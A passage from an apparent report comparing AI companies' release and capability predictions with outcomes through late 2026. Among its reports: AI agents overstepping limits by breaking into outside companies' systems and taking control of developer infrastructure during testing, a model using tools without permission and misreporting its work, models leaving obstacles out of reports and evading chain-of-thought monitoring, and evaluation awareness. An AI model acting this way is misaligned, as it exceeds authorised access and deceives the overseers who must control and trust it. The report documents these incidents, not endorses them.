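Under the rule that "early" means March, the forecast isn't due until March 2027. By early December 2026, AI had made the most progress on the first ability, mostly in mathematics. No outside test had shown a system working reliably on its own for weeks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's findings in November as showing that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A system that matched the best scientists in most disciplines, including computer science, could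 presumably make those contributions.

### How much of its own research Claude leads

Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index in September 2026 to measure its progress toward automated research. The index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Infobae reports that none of the measured tasks ran fully autonomously.

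Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders can't easily check them. The index is still more relevant than AI's share of code because it covers whole tasks. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who extrapolates from the index that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the earlier ones, which is doubtful because a company naturally automates the easiest work first.

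In an outside assessment, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

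Most of this came from AI helping people rather than from agents working alone, which is consistent with a simple calculation. If Claude led 26 per cent of the work and that work took people no time, the remaining 74 per cent would limit the speed-up to 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times. Any further speed-up would have to come from elsewhere, such as AI help with the tasks that people still led.

The estimate of twofold progress warrants caution. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but training compute is only one of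 those inputs.

Readers can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this at the start. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but without the evidence the public has to trust METR's judgement.

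Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys, objecting to the small sample and the framing of the questions.

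Companies can also understate their progress in public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic published a document in August describing a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement was technically consistent with that figure, but it suggested a smaller speed-up than the private one did.

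The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to how much AI accelerates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Although companies have a commercial reason to announce milestones early, they may have regulatory or reputational reasons to delay announcing dangerous ones.

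### What OpenAI still needs by March 2028

OpenAI describes its progress toward the second target as "strong". If success on four-to-eight-hour tasks kept rising by 22 percentage points every seven months, it would reach about 88 per cent by March 2028, though progress is unlikely to be that steady. Even then, the system would reliably finish a day's work chosen by somebody else, but an independent researcher has to choose the work and pursue it for months.

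OpenAI's staff consider this the harder part. They told the company that agents still lacked "research taste" and often produced poor work that needed close review. They credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, some pre-training researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Another said a person had the main idea, but it only worked well after Codex suggested a change.

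That is a small sign of progress toward the target. One researcher believed people were still better at choosing ideas but was not at all sure this would last.

If people remain better at some parts of the job, those parts will limit the pace of the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and that computing capacity may become a tighter limit.

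OpenAI could also choose to slow down. On the weekend of the intern announcement, Pachocki published an essay about the dangers of faster progress. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that he called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI had already paused some training that summer. If it pauses again and misses March 2028, it will not necessarily have misjudged the research.

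| Statement | Date made | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 | Slip | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Claimed on 6 September 2026; work on tasks of a few days not shown | 0 to the claim | 0 to the claim |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Not yet due | None | None |
| OpenAI: AI capable of very small discoveries in 2026 | November 2025 | December 2026 | January 2026, in mathematics | −11 months | −0.8 |
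| OpenAI: more significant discoveries "in 2028 and beyond" | November 2025 | No single date | Claimed in September 2026, in mathematics | None | None |
| Anthropic: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | March 2025 | March 2027 | Not yet due | None | None |

The slip of −11 months mostly reflects the convention of reading "2026" as December.

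## Model releases in 2026: dates kept, moved and cancelled

By 2026 the leading developers had mostly stopped releasing reasoning models and agents as separate products. For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, reasons through problems, operates browsers, edits files and runs software, so one release date covered both the reasoning and agent stages. Companies moved some releases forward because of competition and delayed others because of safety findings. Few of these changes broke a public promise, because companies seldom announced dates in advance. Google was an exception. It promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and missed that date, reportedly because the model was not good enough at programming.

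### GPT-5.2 and the race with Google

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many public tests. At the start of December, Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising and agents for shopping and health. The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but had brought it forward. It came out on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1.

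Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the extra resources had helped but were not the reason the model came out that week. The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI could not have developed GPT-5.2 from scratch in the three weeks after Gemini 3, but it could have shortened the final testing and preparation. If the original date was in late December, competition brought the release forward by three weeks at most.

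The code red also delayed other products, which Altman told staff to put off. Part of its effect was to move people from one project to another, so GPT-5.2 alone does not show that competition sped up OpenAI as a whole.

### Shorter gaps between flagships

OpenAI introduced a new flagship, its most capable general model, in June, September and November 2026, and had planned another for October. The June model, GPT-5.6 Sol, began as a preview. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*, only users the White House had approved could try it at first, and OpenAI planned to widen access over several weeks. Release dates could now depend on the government as well as on a developer's own engineers.

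GPT-6 Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed only 75 days later. These intervals exaggerate the acceleration, because OpenAI decides how large an improvement deserves a new version number. Rivals were moving just as fast. During those 75 days, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some programming tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on a combined index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the index, between Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, about the same as GPT-6 Astra, at roughly a sixth of the cost per task.

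When companies release models often, a model that would have led the field can be ordinary if it comes out two months late. Delays are also easier to hide, because a company can move an unfinished feature into the next model without announcing one.

### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

In July 2026, during testing, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident changed how OpenAI trained and released Astra, although Astra was not involved.

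On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. This is the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out what OpenAI must do as its models become more dangerous. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help;
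- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It said government agencies and outside safety organisations would test the model, but did not give a release date.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. It had first treated a model as High, one level below Critical, only in February. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release "over the past several weeks" while it strengthened and tested protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. It planned to release Astra "soon".

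The rollout began two days later. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reports that a limited set of organisations got access first, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow over the next few days. The public version refuses some advanced cybersecurity requests that OpenAI initially allowed only for a small group of testers, so for security researchers Astra was still closer to a preview. OpenAI also warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

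To justify the release, OpenAI published results from its own tests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and Zvi considers GPT-6 Astra "highly evaluation aware". Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that an experimental version of Astra took control of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing.

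The White House reviewed Astra under a voluntary scheme and, according to Altman, asked for no changes to its safety measures. OpenAI never published the original release date, so outsiders cannot calculate how late the model was. If the delay began after the July incident, it lasted no more than about two months.

### The training pauses

In its first pause, after the July incident, OpenAI stopped certain frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

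The second pause came in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted in Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026). During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research systems and found flaws that the company then fixed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October.

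OpenAI had promised to meet a condition rather than a date. That is a sensible way to plan safety work, since a deadline would pressure staff to declare the repairs finished. But the condition was OpenAI's own confidence, which outsiders can't observe. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in the company's internal safeguards. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the two organizations had not verified the fixes.

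In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing. That summer it paused some of its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had not publicly tied a release date to this work, so the pause does not count as a missed release date.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

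On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and Codex. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done.

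Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes used outside tools and services without asking permission, even where this could be unsafe. It was also better than earlier models at finishing complex tasks. Jain described a trade-off in which an agent that stops at every obstacle is safe but "lazy", while one rewarded in training for persistence may exceed the user's limits.

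Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra a delay, while most other outlets called it a cancellation. Both descriptions have some basis. The model never went on sale, but OpenAI kept its base model for later versions of GPT-6, as Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports. OpenAI planned to find the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward better behaviour. It did release a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

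This report counts GPT-6.1 Astra as cancelled because no product of that name reached customers. If GPT-6.2 Astra was in effect the repaired version, the delay was only one month. OpenAI did not break a public promise in either case, since the October date was an internal plan that the press reported.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and its self-improvement rating

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November and made both available to paying ChatGPT users and developers the same day. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

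On launch day, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the models' risks and safety tests. According to the passages quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement. It is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released outside the company. GPT-6.2 Sol is below High for self-improvement, and both models are rated Critical for cybersecurity.

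In the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, High meant that a model helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would have, compared with how they worked in 2024. This is probably why OpenAI asked its researchers to choose between its latest internal model and such an engineer. Critical required fully automated research, which is closer to OpenAI's target for March 2028.

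The tests behind the rating include finding out why real OpenAI experiments failed, writing faster programs for an OpenAI chip and cutting the time it takes to train a small language model. Zvi highlights a huge jump on the last test. But all the tests he lists give the model a defined problem and a way to measure success, so good results are weak evidence that it has the "research taste" OpenAI's staff still found lacking.

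Both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stronger containment for internal training and testing.

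OpenAI gave poor reporting as one reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The comparisons Zvi quotes are between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how far OpenAI had fixed the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been far more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra and still slightly less honest than GPT-6 Astra. Without results for all three models, outsiders can't tell how consistently OpenAI applied its standard.

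The day after the launch, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". That is plausible, but the pace was still fast, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks after training resumed.

### Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek

At its developer conference in May 2026, Google said it would launch Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but it had not done so by mid-July. Business Today's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, attributes the delay to the model's weakness at programming. In late June Google added more programming examples to the training data, but the model improved less than the company had hoped, and Google went back to an earlier point in training. Google said only that it was testing the model with partners.

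In August the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Google might have shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro and might bring Gemini 4 forward to fill the gap. Google was then eighth among AI laboratories on Artificial Analysis's index, according to 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. By mid-November Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the index. Google's missed date therefore showed a real problem with one model but was a poor guide to the quality of its models five months later.

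Musk's dates for Grok 5 were much less accurate. In August 2025 he said xAI would release it before the end of the year, and in November he moved the release to the first quarter of 2026. xAI's entry in SemiAnalysis's August 2026 comparison of the laboratories was still Grok 4.5. By then Grok 5 was at least eight months late by the first date and five by the second. Musk set the second date only about four months ahead, but it was no more accurate than most plans made much further in advance.

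Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse family over safety and security concerns. In August, DeepSeek released a version of V4 Flash, one of its V4 models, but limited what it promised by labelling that version experimental.

### What a safety delay says about capability

A release can be late because the model is too weak or because it is dangerously capable. Google missed its June target for Gemini 3.5 Pro because the model reportedly could not program well enough, which is evidence that the planned capability had not arrived. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra partly because it was so good at breaking into computers, which suggests fast progress rather than slow.

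Release dates can lag behind a developer's actual progress through the stages in its roadmap. In September 2026 OpenAI had a model that was better at complex tasks than anything it sold, and the public got comparable or better abilities in November at the earliest. If developers hold back more models for safety, the gap between what exists and what customers can use will grow, and release dates will become a worse measure of capability.

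However, safety and capability are harder to separate for agents than for chatbots. A human assistant who spends a client's money without permission and misreports it is bad at the job, even if they work quickly. OpenAI's third level describes systems that act on a user's behalf, so respecting the user's limits is arguably part of reaching it. On that view, GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the third level, much as the unreliable Siri of 2025 did. The argument doesn't apply to GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating, which concerned what the model could do if misused as well as whether it followed instructions.

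Companies also choose which reason to give, and a safety concern sounds better than poor performance, especially when executives are calling for the industry to slow down. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-6 Astra is fairly credible, because the company published a rating that required it to accept stricter controls. For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI named specific faults, but its explanation relies on tests that only OpenAI ran.

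The tables record a safety delay like any other, because customers waited either way.

### The promises compared

| Statement | Date made | Promised date | Actual date | Slip | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: Grok 5 before the end of 2025 | August 2025 | December 2025 | Not out by August 2026 | At least 8 months | At least 2 |
| Musk: Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 | November 2025 | March 2026 | Not out by August 2026 | At least 5 months | At least 1.3 |
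| Press reports, not OpenAI: GPT-5.2 later in December | December 2025 | December 2025 | 11 December 2025 | Not a company promise | None |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra "soon" | 1 September 2026 | No date | 3 September 2026, start of rollout | None | None |
| OpenAI: training to resume once it is confident in new safeguards | September 2026 | No date | 1 October 2026 | None | None |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra, announced on release | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | No lead time | None |

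The cancelled products have no slip, so the last column gives the time from the planned month to the release of the same company's next comparable model.

| Cancelled product | Date made | Promised date | What happened | Wait for a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini 3.5 Pro | May 2026 | June 2026 | Reported shelved in August 2026 | 3 months, to the restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon |
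| Press reports, not OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | October 2026 | Shelved on 28 September 2026 | 1 month, to GPT-6.2 Astra |

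## Company dates compared with outside forecasts, and why they miss

AI developers kept 8 of the 18 dated release promises in the earlier tables, and their median slip was one month. Outside forecasters were often wrong too, but usually in the other direction. Most expected AI's test scores and revenue to grow more slowly than they did.

### The release promises taken together

The tally below combines the tables on reasoning models, agents and 2026 releases. It includes a promise only if the company itself gave a date for a product, so it leaves out press reports of internal plans, undated promises and predictions about what a system would be able to do.

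| | Reasoning models | Agents | Releases in 2026 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated promises | 9 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| On time or early | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 (44%) |
| Late | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Cancelled | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Median slip | 0 | 1 month | At least 6.5 months | 1 month |
| Median slip ratio | 0 | 0.3 | At least 1.6 | 0.3 |

The medians exclude Gemini 3.5 Pro because it was cancelled and so has no slip to measure. If it counted as the worst delay, the overall median slip would still be one month and the median ratio would be almost 0.4.

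The record seems to get worse from left to right mostly because the mix of companies changes. OpenAI made eight of the nine promises about reasoning models, while the three in the 2026 column came from Google and xAI. Across all the tables, OpenAI kept six of its nine promises, and the other companies together kept two of nine.

The tally counts GPT-4.5 and the new Siri as delivered on the day their previews came out. If only finished products counted, GPT-4.5 would count as never delivered, Apple's first promise about Siri would be at least 18 months late, and its second would not yet be due. The companies would then have kept 6 of 17 promises (35 per cent), with a median slip ratio of 0.5.

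The sample is small. The 18 promises cover only 14 products, because companies made two promises each about o3, GPT-5, Siri and Grok 5. Even if the sample were random, 8 successes out of 18 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25 to 66 per cent. Developers tend to name a date when a product is nearly ready, which makes them look more reliable than they are. Press coverage has the opposite effect, because journalists write more about a famous delay such as Siri's than about a minor tool that came out on time. The median lead time was three months, and only Apple promised anything more than six months ahead.

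### Why lists of failed predictions don't give a hit rate

Public lists of failed AI predictions are much longer than this tally, but they don't show how many predictions their compilers left out, so ten misses could come from 12 predictions or 1,000.

Including successful predictions as well as failed ones helps only if the compiler didn't pick predictions because they were striking. Most of the 2025 predictions that jessicata collected and graded overestimated AI. In surveys that asked hundreds of people the same questions about 2025, respondents were mostly about right or too cautious. This difference is consistent with jessicata's warning that the collection favours people who expect impressive AI.

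Calculating a forecaster's hit rate requires a record of every prediction they made. The State of AI Report publishes its own record of 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which is a hit rate of 48 per cent if only full hits count. Even this rate is hard to compare with other forecasters' rates, because the report deliberately predicts unusual events and could have scored far higher with safer predictions.

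### Researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, including writing a school history essay and folding laundry. For each task, the researchers gave the years by which they thought there was a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that AI could do it.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that AI had reached ten of the milestones, about one more than the researchers' probabilities implied. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25.

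The researchers scored 0.19. Multiplying or dividing all their expected times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to about 0.27, so their dates were not consistently early or late. They underestimated progress in writing and programming and overestimated it in games and robotics. Levermore had to make some subjective judgements, and he rounded many of the probabilities down, which probably made the researchers look worse than they were.

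AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and the forecasts were much less accurate. According to Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast. The researchers surveyed had given eight of them less than a 10 per cent chance of coming so early. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones about three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

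Alexander also found that no milestone had come later than forecast, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because he was writing in 2023 and none of the median dates fell before 2024. The eight big surprises are a more serious failure of the forecasts.

He suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the current year is. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the typical milestone date moved three years later. The wording of a question also changed the answers by decades. In 2016 the researchers' median date was 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines that could do every occupation.

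A newer survey may have missed by even more. More than 1,000 AI researchers answered it in December 2024, according to Todd (2026), *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium problems, was about 2054. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 holds up, that date would be about 28 years too late.

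### A tournament and an expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month forecasting tournament in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people who had done unusually well in earlier tournaments). Participants forecast alone and then in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for good arguments (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

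By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could grade 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
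| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did worse. General caution about technology doesn't explain this, because they were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it actually cost $7.50. The same improvement in language models produced all four AI results, so they are not independent surprises. According to Hadshar, only five to nine of the AI experts answered the questions about when advanced AI would arrive.

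Across all 38 questions, the typical participant did no better than a simple program that extended the existing trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but it didn't clearly beat the program.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best model of 2026 would solve 14 per cent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and that the best of 2030 would solve 33 per cent. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at the time, so a score of 33 per cent meant solving five. The forecast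 was too low, but probably by less than the four-year error suggests.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. Progress from that one model was about as large as the panel had expected over roughly eight months.

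### Forecasters who expected fast progress

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked a more optimistic group for forecasts about 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through the website's newsletter or its posts on X. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030.

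| Question about the end of 2025 | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
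| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were close, apart from Cybench. OpenAI announced o3's scores around the time of the survey, which may have helped some respondents. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the starting figure was outdated and partly because respondents expected revenue to double or triple, when it grew nearly fivefold.

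The respondents correctly thought that OpenAI would probably raise its own risk ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy. But they gave only a 30 per cent chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes AI taking over its own development during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group's review of the scenario's first months, estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, compared with a predicted 85. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October rather than in June as predicted, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above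 the predicted $18 billion.

The 65 per cent figure depends on how the group combined its results. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent, but nearly half of them concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. The group also graded its own predictions, although it published its calculations. Todd puts the pace at 70 to 90 per cent after a later update.

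Progress slower than the AI 2027 scenario does not necessarily make it a bad forecast, because its authors never claimed that every detail was likely. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Todd describes the scenario as the course they thought most likely, which came earlier than their median date.

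The group's dates have moved a great deal since. They moved later during 2025. In November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, Lifland moved his median for a "superhuman AI researcher" from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but thinks people should have made it months earlier, because the companies had already been describing this pace. An outside forecast can go out of date within weeks, so it helps to check when the forecaster last revised it before comparing it with a company's target.

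### Benchmarks, revenue and effects on society

| Forecasters | Benchmarks | Revenue | Effects on work and society |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | Mostly close | Much too low | Public concern too high |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for 2025 and 2026 | Too low | Too low | Use of AI at work slightly too low |
| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | Too high on programming | Slightly too low | Speed-up of AI research too high |
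| Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for 2025 | No comparable forecast | No comparable forecast | Change in companies' work too high |

Todd, a member of the panel, reports its results on revenue and work. The panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Most panellists expected people to use AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. Todd also says that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or the size of the economy by now.

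A developer can raise a benchmark score by improving a model, but a company that buys the model has to change how people work before its output rises. Benchmark scores can therefore rise much sooner than economic output. Revenue fits this explanation less well, since customers paid far more than forecasters expected. But customers may be paying for experiments that don't yet help them, and a few heavy users can account for much of the spending.

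Naam argues that outsiders now make the opposite mistake by treating benchmark results as a guide to real work. He finds that from June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could reliably finish inside the company grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. If he is right, a forecaster could underestimate next year's benchmark scores and still overestimate how much office work agents will be able to do.

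### What developers know and what they stand to gain

Developers have seen models that outsiders haven't, know how much computing power they have ordered, and decide when to release a product. If an outsider and a company disagree about what the company will release in two months, it makes sense to believe the company.

OpenAI's short-range record supports this. But xAI also sees its own unreleased models, and it missed all three of its dates. Google could test Gemini 3.5 Pro every day, yet it promised the model a month ahead and never delivered it. Knowing a model well is therefore not enough to predict its release date if its problems turn out to be hard to fix. Control over releases also lets a company keep a date by changing the product. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 on the schedule it gave in February, but had not yet merged its reasoning and ordinary models.

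Inside knowledge has been less useful for predicting capabilities. Altman's offhand guess that very large discoveries would come in 2026 looks far better than the surveyed researchers' date of 2054, but OpenAI later forecast only "very small" discoveries. Todd credits one of the few successful predictions about mathematics to Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who was not running an AI laboratory at the time.

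Developers did worst when predicting how AI would change work, as in Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code. The outcomes depended on customers and other companies, and developers have no special information about either.

Todd nevertheless thinks that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months, a slip ratio of 0 to 2. Amodei's prediction fits this rule only if it was about Anthropic's own code rather than everyone's.

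The main argument against trusting developers' dates is that developers benefit when people believe them. An early date can help a company raise money for data centres, attract researchers who want to work for the leader, and keep customers from choosing a rival. *The Economist* wrote that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

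Incentives don't explain everything. If they did, company dates would nearly always be too early, but developers met or beat almost half their release dates, and OpenAI's forecast of small discoveries was too cautious. A company also has good reason not to announce a date if customers will see it miss that date two months later.

The incentives are probably stronger when a claim is distant or vague, or when a company judges its own success. OpenAI judged its own research intern, and Anthropic's executives gave a higher figure for AI-written code than the company's later count. A developer's claim to have reached a stage therefore deserves much more skepticism than a release date it gives for next month.

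Outside forecasters have interests too. They gain readers and funding when their subject seems urgent, and a well-known sceptic may find it embarrassing to change sides. But most of the survey respondents and panellists behind the median forecasts had no product to sell, and other people graded their answers.

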